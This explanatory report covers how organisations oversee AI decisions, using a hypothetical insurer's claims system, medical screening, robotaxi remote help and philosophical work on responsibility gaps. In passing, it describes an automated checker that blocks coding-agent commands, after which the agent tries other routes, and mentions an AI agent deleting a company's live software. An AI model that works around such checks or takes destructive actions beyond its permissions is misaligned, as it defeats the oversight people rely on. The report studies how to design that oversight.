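| Refuse an ordinary claim | Yes, if somebody notices | Days | Moderate | Two-day delay, with approval for the riskiest cases |
| Refuse emergency accommodation | No | Hours | Severe | Approval by a person who has phoned the customer |
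| Block payments during a suspected fraud attack | Mostly | Seconds | Possibly large | Automatic block within set limits, with review inside an hour |
| Change how the system reads a policy clause | Only by reopening many claims | Weeks | Large in total | Approval of the change, a trial on closed claims, then monitoring |

### How users of coding agents change their oversight

People who use an agent every day tend to move from approving its actions to monitoring them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

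Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start than those who gave up after 20.

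Like an override rate, an interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions went through. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often stepped in to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). To learn whether monitoring is safer than approval, researchers would have to randomly assign users to one or the other and count the seeded errors each group stopped.

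The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

The company also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Of these, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, and the study doesn't report how much harm they could do. People had some involvement in 67% of the actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

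Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company sells these agents and benefits from lighter rules, though the low detection rates in its later test of approval prompts give its view some support. Anthropic notes that developers can usually test code before releasing it. A claims department has no comparable test for whether a refusal was right, so its staff may have less chance to learn when to step in.

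### Breast screening with fewer second readings

The best evidence for a redesigned review process comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

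Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported process reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the process also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women screened compared with 5.0.

A better test of what screening missed is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). The trial's goal was to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It met that goal, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, but it did not establish that AI support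 reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. Extra detections raise sensitivity even if some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms. But most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

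A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so the trial supports using AI to decide which cases need a second reader, but not removing the first. The software also influenced the first reader by marking the images. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes that study's design, in which two radiologists read each examination and a high AI score sent it to a joint discussion even if neither had selected it. This protects the readers' independence but still requires a second reading.

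MASAI also tested only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one on past examinations. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the new version to 93.5%. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but a clinic that installs it is no longer running the process the trial tested, and should check its workload and missed cancers again.

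### Robotaxis that ask for help

Robotaxi companies rely on escalation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These workers answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice, which it can then accept or reject. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the staff work in the Philippines. A US-based team handles collisions and contact with the emergency services.

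Remote staff have different powers at different companies. Waymo's staff do not steer or drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from March 2026 based on letters from seven companies. None of the seven would disclose how often its staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether one worker for every 43 cars is enough.

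All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The worker was there to help when the car was uncertain, but neither the worker nor the car's own safeguards prevented the mistake. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

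Human review can also fall behind when many requests arrive at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is hard for workers who handle each car separately.

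Such a backlog can form quickly. If all 3,000 cars are on the road, each asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, an average of 50 of the 70 workers are busy. If a power cut doubles the number of questions, the work needs 100 people, and the queue at first grows by 30 cars a minute. Staffing for average demand therefore gives little protection against an event that affects the whole fleet.

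Stopping the car is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. Several companies told Markey's office that a car will usually pull over if it cannot reach a remote worker in time. That is sensible for one car, but many stopped cars can obstruct a fire engine. Breast clinics hardly face this problem, because they book appointments in advance and a mammogram can wait a day to be read.

### An automated first reviewer

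Some organisations put a second AI system between the first one and the human reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does. When its classifier blocks a command, the agent tries another route, and a person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. This figure measures convenience and provides little information about safety.

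The checker can make the same errors as the system it checks, especially if both use similar models or work from the same documents. Suppose the insurer's checker catches 90% of errors in a vendor's test. If the system makes 20 errors a day, the checker should catch 18 at that rate. But if half of those errors come from a clause that both misread in the same way, and the checker catches only 10% of that half and 90% of the rest, it will catch 10 a day. The human reviewer will probably never see the other 10, because the checker has marked them as safe.

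Anthropic tried to make its checker more independent by limiting what it receives. According to Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode, the checker gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't get the contents of files and web pages the agent reads, which could contain hostile instructions. But without this information, the checker can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

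In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A similar checker at the insurer might treat a customer's consent to a repair as consent to a cash settlement.

Whoever sets the checker's threshold decides how many errors get through. Anthropic's checker has a fast first stage, which on its own missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders actions the first one blocks, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This may be a good trade-off for programming, where constant interruptions make people careless, but an insurer might choose differently for refusals of emergency accommodation.

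A claims handler cannot reasonably answer for an error in a case they never received. At the insurer, the head of claims should approve the threshold, answer for the misses that result from it, and have people review a random sample of what the checker passes. The provider should answer for any difference between how the checker performs and how it was described. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". He can choose how to supervise his own work, which a claims handler usually can't, and he goes back to checking by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

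### Testing the whole process before release

The accuracy of an AI system on its own doesn't settle how well it will work with its reviewers. The READY framework of Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Scale AI, therefore tests people and system together. It has three phases:

1. Run the system on representative cases and record its results, its steps and its costs. The organisation defines success beforehand and can include the method, so that the fruit-fly agent would fail despite its correct answer.
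2. Compare different review policies on these cases and choose the cheapest one that is reliable enough. If π is a policy, C(π) its cost, R(π) the share of cases that people and AI together complete successfully and Y the target, this means minimising C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y.
3. Freeze that policy and test it on new cases. It qualifies only if the results support the target with enough statistical confidence.

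The new cases matter because a policy can look good by luck on the cases used to choose it. The organisation can also add a limit on severe losses, because a process may reach its average target while failing badly on a few cases. If no policy meets the requirements, the framework does not support deployment with any of the policies the organisation tried.

An organisation can test many review policies on saved results if reviewers only accept finished work or take it over. If an intervention changes what happens next, the organisation has to run or simulate the process. The insurer could use closed claims to choose how many risky decisions to review, but it would need a live trial to learn how reviewers behave when the queue is long or what customers do during a two-day delay.

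Such tests need large samples when errors are rare. Suppose the insurer wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of claims are still wrongly decided after review. In a test of 10,000 claims, it could allow at most 12 wrong outcomes. The process that reviews the riskiest tenth of claims leaves an average of 11.6 wrong outcomes, so it would pass only about 60% of the time even though it meets the target. At half an hour per claim, establishing the right answers for the test would take 5,000 hours. The insurer could set a looser target for ordinary claims and devote more of its testing to the decisions that do the worst harm.

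### A process for the insurer

Suppose the insurer lets its improved system make ordinary payments up to £5,000 by itself, and software outside the system enforces that cap. A person approves larger payments, which the risk score always puts in the riskiest tenth. The system can recommend refusing emergency accommodation but cannot send the refusal letter. Other refusals wait two days before they go out. Decisions take effect only while a duty manager is at work. Duty managers cover two seven-hour shifts, so decisions made overnight wait until morning.

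The daily staffing would be as follows, assuming 60 proposed refusals of emergency accommodation outside the riskiest tenth:

| Work | Claims a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or change decisions in the riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 6 | 100 |
| Phone customers before refusing emergency accommodation | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Check random low-risk claims | 90 | 6 | 9 |
| Review seeded errors | 53 | 6 | 5 |
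| Decide random claims without AI | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Monitor the system | – | – | 14 |
| Total | | | 198 |

This takes about 29 people, not counting cover for holidays and sickness, compared with 143 to review everything. At £60 an hour, it costs about £11,900 a day before any bonuses, less than half of the £25,200 of harm that reviewers prevent in the riskiest tenth alone. The unaided decisions also serve as a blind check on the system because staff choose the claims for them at random.

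Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun or escalate a concern. At the insurer, the duty manager can stop any type of decision without asking permission. A reviewer who finds the same mistake twice can pause that type of claim until the duty manager has looked at it. Only the head of claims, as accountable owner, can restart it, after staff have found the cause and the other affected claims. A false alarm doesn't reduce anyone's pay or harm their appraisal.

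A switch that stops the whole system would be almost unusable by itself, because even if all 29 people dropped their other work, they could decide only about 400 claims a day without AI, leaving 9,600 waiting. The duty manager therefore also needs switches for separate types of decision, such as one that stops refusals for water damage while payments for stolen bicycles continue. Staff should practise using them, including making the phone calls and sending the letters that follow a stop.

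The insurer must also decide in advance what to do when a storm brings 3,000 high-risk claims a day instead of 1,000. Postponing the unaided decisions frees 50 hours a day, so reviewers can handle 1,500 claims at the normal six minutes each. If the other 1,500 consist of 1,000 proposed payments below the cap and 500 proposed refusals, the insurer makes the payments and checks a sample later, while the refusals wait for a person. After a three-day storm, 1,500 refusals will be waiting, and reviewers can clear them in three more days using the 50 spare hours a day.

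Under this rule, no refusal takes effect because a reviewer ran out of time. If the unreviewed payments have the usual error rate of 1.4%, they could cost the insurer about £25,000 a day in errors that reviewers would have caught. It is fair for the insurer to bear this cost, because it chose how many reviewers to employ. Dishonest claimants might exploit a storm, so the cap stays in force and the random checks continue. The duty manager records each use of the rule, and the head of claims must make up the postponed unaided work within a month. If the rule applies on more than five days in a quarter, the head of claims must hire more reviewers or send the system fewer claims.

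## Who can fairly be held responsible for an AI's decision

Even if everyone at the insurer follows this process, about a dozen wrong decisions will take effect on an average day. When one of them does serious harm, the customer, the regulator and the insurer's staff will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose an engineer at the provider writes an update that misreads an exclusion in the insurer's household policies. The insurer's rules require every update to be tested on closed claims, but the operations director skips the test to save a week. The system then refuses a family's valid claim for a burst pipe. A reviewer approves the refusal because her screen shows only the system's summary of the exclusion, and the family spends the winter in a damp house.

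| Kind | Meaning | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The person's act or omission helped to bring about the outcome | The engineer, the operations director and the reviewer |
| Role responsibility | The person's job includes duties that bear on the outcome | The reviewer, who must check refusals, and the director, who must run the trial |
| Accountability | The person must explain the outcome, answer criticism of it and put it right | The head of claims |
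| Blameworthiness | The person did wrong without a good excuse, so others may fairly criticise or resent them | The operations director |
| Liability | The law requires the person or organisation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty | The insurer, and perhaps the provider |

The head of claims has to explain what happened, even if they were on holiday when the director skipped the trial. The reviewer helped cause the harm, but she did everything her screen allowed her to do. The insurer may have to pay whether or not anyone at the company deserves blame, because courts have separate rules for compensation.

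A person can also deserve blame without causing harm. If the insurer looks only at outcomes, it will punish a careless reviewer whose cases happened to include an error and praise an equally careless colleague whose cases didn't.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which an AI causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would create many such situations. His argument has five steps:

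1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal behaviour and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it meets in use. Its designers cannot read what a neural network has learned, and no manual can predict it.
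4. People often cannot make up for this by supervising the machine, because it has more information than they do, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control, and it would be unjust to blame either.

In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn its traffic patterns by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible. But a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make mistakes, and nobody could have predicted or prevented this wait.

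Matthias accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss and blames no one. He worries that such cases will become common, because people will not give up machines that do useful work that nothing simpler can do.

### Objections to the argument

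Some critics reply that people keep control by choosing whether to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. They also discuss Roorda, who argues that military commanders remain responsible for an autonomous weapon if they follow proper procedures in deciding to deploy it, even if nobody approves each attack. Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue in *The accountability vacuum* that when an AI agent "decides" to delete a company's live software, a person defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

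Matthias anticipates part of this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of the dangers, but he separates this from responsibility for the executive's wait, and adds that no safer system may have existed. That last point is less convincing for the insurer, which could have left refusals to people. But he is right that choosing to take a risk is different from being to blame for the outcome. If the insurer tested its system well and had good reasons to use it, it may have done nothing wrong when a claim is decided wrongly, just as a surgeon may lose a patient in a well-judged operation.

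People who choose to deploy a system also bear less responsibility if they could not understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue against Roorda that a procedure can require commanders to assess a weapon's reliability, its software security and its ability to comply with the law in a particular place, but cannot ensure that they are able to do so. A head of claims who signs a deployment form may likewise be unable to assess the system.

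Another objection is that blame rarely depends on foreseeing the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he could not have known which child would step into the road. The insurer likewise knows roughly how many of its daily decisions are wrong and which kinds of claim they tend to come from, but not which decisions they are. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic about how most lifts perform is no guarantee against a particular error, so it does not help to settle responsibility. This seems to dismiss the statistic too quickly, because people who can foresee a kind of harm and could reduce it at little expense are at fault if they don't. Reviews of the riskiest tenth of claims easily pay for themselves, so an insurer that refused to buy them would have no good excuse for the errors those reviews would have caught.

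His third step is also weaker for a system that changes only when the provider updates it. The insurer can test each version before using it, which nobody can do with lifts that never stop learning. But the insurer still cannot read what the system has learned, so tests could miss a kind of error that nobody had reason to look for.

An expert could fill the gap by verifying each decision and taking responsibility for it. Matthias dismisses this option because the system in his example diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no expert. The insurer does have experts, but if they catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they review, they cannot fairly be blamed for the other 40% merely because they approved those decisions.

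An organisation may also have had enough control even though no individual in it did. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a company can itself fairly be blamed if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and can act on its judgment. At the insurer, the complaints team may have seen ten unusual refusals while the software team knew about the update. Neither team knew enough to stop the harm, but the insurer could have arranged for them to talk.

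But blaming the company can let individuals off too easily. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to see the part key individuals played. Medsker and Virmani write that when an agent goes wrong, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". But people can be at fault even when they are hard to identify. A record of who skipped the trial, and when, would make it much easier to identify the operations director's role.

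Finally, somebody can answer for an outcome without deserving blame for it. Matthias himself distinguishes between being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked and being a fair target for resentment or praise. Even if nobody deserves resentment, the insurer can appoint a person who must explain the refusal, pay the family and correct the fault. Nissenbaum calls this answerability. It gives the family most of what they need if the explanation covers why the insurer used the system and how the insurer tested it. They may still feel that someone wronged them and that nobody will admit it.

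These objections leave a much smaller gap than Matthias described. It covers kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect, made by systems that people chose, tested and monitored with care. The insurer's case falls well outside it because the insurer skipped a trial.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent responsibility gaps by design. They start from "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and governments use in debates about autonomous weapons, and define two conditions that a system must meet:

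- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts were different in a way that mattered, its behaviour would change to match.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

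A system can give correct answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs it was trained on had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The insurer's system might similarly learn to detect fraud from clumsy wording, and refuse an honest customer who writes badly.

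The tracing condition fails if the people who understand the system are not the ones who feel responsible for what it does. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same split could easily arise between the provider's engineers and the insurer's head of claims.

If the insurer cut its reviews from six minutes to 20 seconds, eight people could check all 10,000 claims for about £3,300 a day instead of £60,000, and every decision would still have a human in the loop. But in 20 seconds, a reviewer can read only the customer's name, the amount and the recommendation. She would approve a refusal whether page four of the file was blank or held a plumber's report that proved the claim valid. Her review therefore does nothing to help the process track the facts. The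 AI system might track them by itself, but then the control does not come from her.

She doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either. She knows that people may blame her, but she has no chance to learn when the system misreads a policy. A head of claims could satisfy it if they have measured what a 20-second review catches and accept responsibility for the rest. Suppose tests with seeded errors show that reviewers catch 60% in six minutes but only 5% in 20 seconds. Of every 95 errors that get through at 20 seconds, reviewers would have caught about 55 in six minutes, and whoever set the shorter limit is responsible for those.

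Twenty seconds may be plenty for some decisions, such as whether a photograph shows a cracked phone screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't set a general threshold, because how responsive a system must be, and to whose reasons, depends on the setting. Under their account, a system can also do wrong while under meaningful human control. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and clearly to blame, and the same is true of an insurer that shortens reviews to let wrongful refusals through.

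### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame whoever is easiest to see. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

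Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

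Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, and that the operator's position in the system also matters. Her argument rests on a few chosen cases and concerns public perception more than law, so it doesn't establish how often operators take undeserved blame. But it does suggest that 20-second reviews are risky, because they attach a reviewer's name to every decision while giving the reviewer little influence over any of them.

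### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

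Phone records showed that the driver was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's screen, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

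The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms, and gave the driver no warning during that time. By then the car could not stop within the limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

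Uber had also removed other protections. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that showed drivers looking away. The danger was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its training covered pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block.

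The NTSB listed Uber's weak safety procedures, Arizona's poor oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

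Only the driver faced criminal charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

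Elish discussed the case before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was still unclear whether the driver had been looking at her phone. The final findings make it a less clear example of a moral crumple zone. The driver had a good deal of control, since she could have put the phone away and watched the road. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, its term for this loss of vigilance, and found that Uber had not taken effective steps against it. Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, then removed much of what would have protected others when she failed.

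The concept fits how the authorities divided the blame better than it fits the driver's own conduct. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver's fault does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Criminal charges are also a poor measure of the company's fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, which are harder to establish when many employees each made part of a decision.

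### Three reviewers

Suppose three of the insurer's reviewers, Ruth, Daniel and Joan, each handle a valid burst-pipe claim that the system has marked for refusal. In all three cases, the insurer wrongly refuses the claim.

Ruth has six minutes and the full file. She sees a warning at the top that the policy wording changed this week and that she should read the exclusion herself. She understands the warning and can reverse the decision, but she approves it without reading the exclusion because she wants to leave early. She deserves blame. She would have a better excuse if the same warning had appeared on all 70 of her claims that day and had mattered on only one. Whoever designed the warnings would then share the blame. The operations director who skipped the trial is to blame in either case.

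Daniel sees the same warning but has 20 seconds, and opening and reading the policy would take two minutes. He isn't to blame for missing the error, but the manager who set the time limit may be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. Daniel should therefore tell his manager that 20 seconds is too short, if he can do so safely. After that, the manager can no longer claim not to have known. If Daniel also has to tick a box stating that he has read the file, he makes about 1,260 false statements a day. He is partly to blame for those, though less than a manager who makes them a condition of his job.

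Joan finds the error and reverses the refusal, but her manager reinstates it to meet a monthly target, so the manager is to blame. But if the software records only which reviewer opened the case, an investigator will find Joan's name beside a wrong refusal. The log needs to show who made the final decision and what Joan recommended. If the harm could be severe, Joan may also have a duty to go over her manager's head, depending on what she would risk by doing so.

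### What fair blame requires

The three cases differ in what the reviewer was able to do. Matthias's condition for blame, that a person knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives, implies four requirements for a reviewer:

- **Information:** the evidence of the error is in the file or within reach.
- **Time:** the reviewer can examine that evidence before having to decide.
- **Skill:** the reviewer can recognise what the evidence means.
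- **Authority:** the reviewer can change the outcome, without a penalty for doing so.

If any of these four conditions is missing, even a careful reviewer would probably have let the error through, so carelessness cannot explain the harm. All four may occur together less often than managers suppose. If each were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would be present in only 66%.

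People who lack one of these through their own fault are not excused. Philosophers often use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash but is to blame for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a reviewer who skipped the training without good reason cannot use a lack of skill as an excuse.

The insurer can check whether a reviewer had a fair chance by giving the same file to ten competent colleagues under the same conditions. If eight of them catch the error, the reviewer probably fell short, but if only one does, the process is more likely at fault. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so it would be hard to justify singling out any one of them. Because a mistake most people make can still be careless, the insurer should ask the ten colleagues to take full care, so that the results show what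 was possible under those conditions.

The same requirements apply to managers. If the provider gave the head of claims false error rates, the manager lacked information and the provider is to blame instead, unless the manager had good reason to doubt the figures. Some laws also require organisations to appoint reviewers with the competence and authority for the job, so failing to do so can itself be a fault.

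### Paying someone to take the blame

An insurer might offer its eight reviewers, who have 20 seconds per claim, an extra £20,000 a year each to accept responsibility for every claim they approve. People accept risk for money, and an outside firm could reasonably agree to pay for errors it had little chance of catching if its fee covered the cost. Such a contract can transfer a financial loss but not blame, which depends on what people did with the control they had. The family with the burst pipe also never agreed to the contract, and still has a legitimate complaint against whoever set the time limit.

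A reviewer who takes the money is helping to deceive customers if she knows that her approval will lead them to believe someone read their claims. She may deserve blame for that, apart from any blame for the AI's decision. How much she deserves depends partly on whether she could afford to refuse the money.

Senior managers also receive higher pay partly because they must answer for other people's mistakes. This is fair only if they have the authority to prevent those mistakes. The head of claims can hire reviewers, lengthen reviews or stop the system, and so can reasonably accept a duty to explain and correct errors that somebody else made.

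Paying scapegoats would also be cheap for the insurer. The eight bonuses would cost £160,000 a year, while replacing six-minute reviews with 20-second ones saves about £57,000 a day. Three days of savings would cover a year's bonuses, leaving the insurer little reason to pay for effective reviews.

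## What organisations must provide: named owners, competent reviewers and time

At the insurer, someone who never sees the claims usually decides whether a review lasts six minutes or 20 seconds. The insurer can hold that person to account only if it has settled beforehand who decides what.

### Dividing the duties

The head of claims, as accountable owner, decides which claims the system may handle, how long reviews last and at which risk scores a claim goes to a person. One named person should hold these powers, because members of a committee can each say later that they relied on the others.

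The operations department runs the system from day to day. It schedules the reviewers, installs updates and reports how many claims come in. Risk and compliance staff decide which tests an update must pass, and measure error and detection rates with seeded errors and blind second reviews. They should not report to the head of claims, who could pressure them to produce good figures. They should not set the length of reviews either, because they would then be assessing their own decision.

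Reviewers judge individual claims, record what they would have decided and report mistakes that recur. The board decides how much harm the insurer will accept and approves the oversight budget. It cannot check claims, but every quarter it can ask for the error rate after review, the detection rate, the minutes per review and the number of times someone stopped the system. The chief risk officer should send the board these figures directly.

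Under this division, the operations director in the burst-pipe case could not have skipped the trial on his own, because the software would not accept any update until risk staff had recorded a pass. Risk staff will sometimes be wrong to block an update, so a manager may need a way to overrule them. The board should be told whenever a manager does so.

### Savings in one budget, errors in another

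Suppose the operations department pays the 14 people who review the riskiest tenth of claims, and its director cuts all 14 posts. The department saves £6,000 a day, but another 8.4 wrong decisions a day take effect and do £25,200 of harm. If customers bear two-thirds of that (£16,800), the complaints and legal departments bear the other £8,400. The insurer as a whole is then £2,400 a day worse off, although the operations director has met a savings target. The saving appears in the first month's accounts, while complaints arrive over the following year, when the director may have moved to another job.

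The insurer could correct this by charging the operations department for the expected harm from errors as well as for the reviews. Banks similarly charge a lending department for its expected loan losses. With reviews, 11.6 errors a day take effect, so the department would pay £34,800 a day for errors and £6,000 for reviewers. Without reviews, it would pay £60,000 a day for errors. Keeping the reviewers would then save the director £19,200 a day. The insurer could use the charge to find and compensate the customers it has wronged.

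The charge has to include customers' losses, or the director could save money by cutting reviews. If it covered only the £1,000 that each error costs the insurer, the director would pay £20,000 a day without reviews and £17,600 with them. If reviewers also needed bonuses to stay attentive, at about £9.47 per review, the daily cost with reviews would rise to about £21,100.

The charge depends on the estimated error rate, so a director who reported 0.1% instead of 0.2% would halve it. The risk staff should therefore make the estimate. Ninety random checks a day on low-risk claims find only about one error a month, so the charge for those claims should be based on at least a year of results. Charging only for errors that are discovered would be simpler, but the department would then save money whenever an error went unnoticed.

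Another option is to move the review budget from operations to the risk department. The insurer can set it as a ratio, such as ten review hours per 1,000 claims, so that if claims grow to 20,000 a day, reviewers get 200 hours instead of 100. This prevents operations from spreading the same hours over more claims. But the risk department gains nothing from paying customers sooner, and it may keep reviewing every claim after the error rate has fallen to 0.2% and most reviews are no longer worth their cost.

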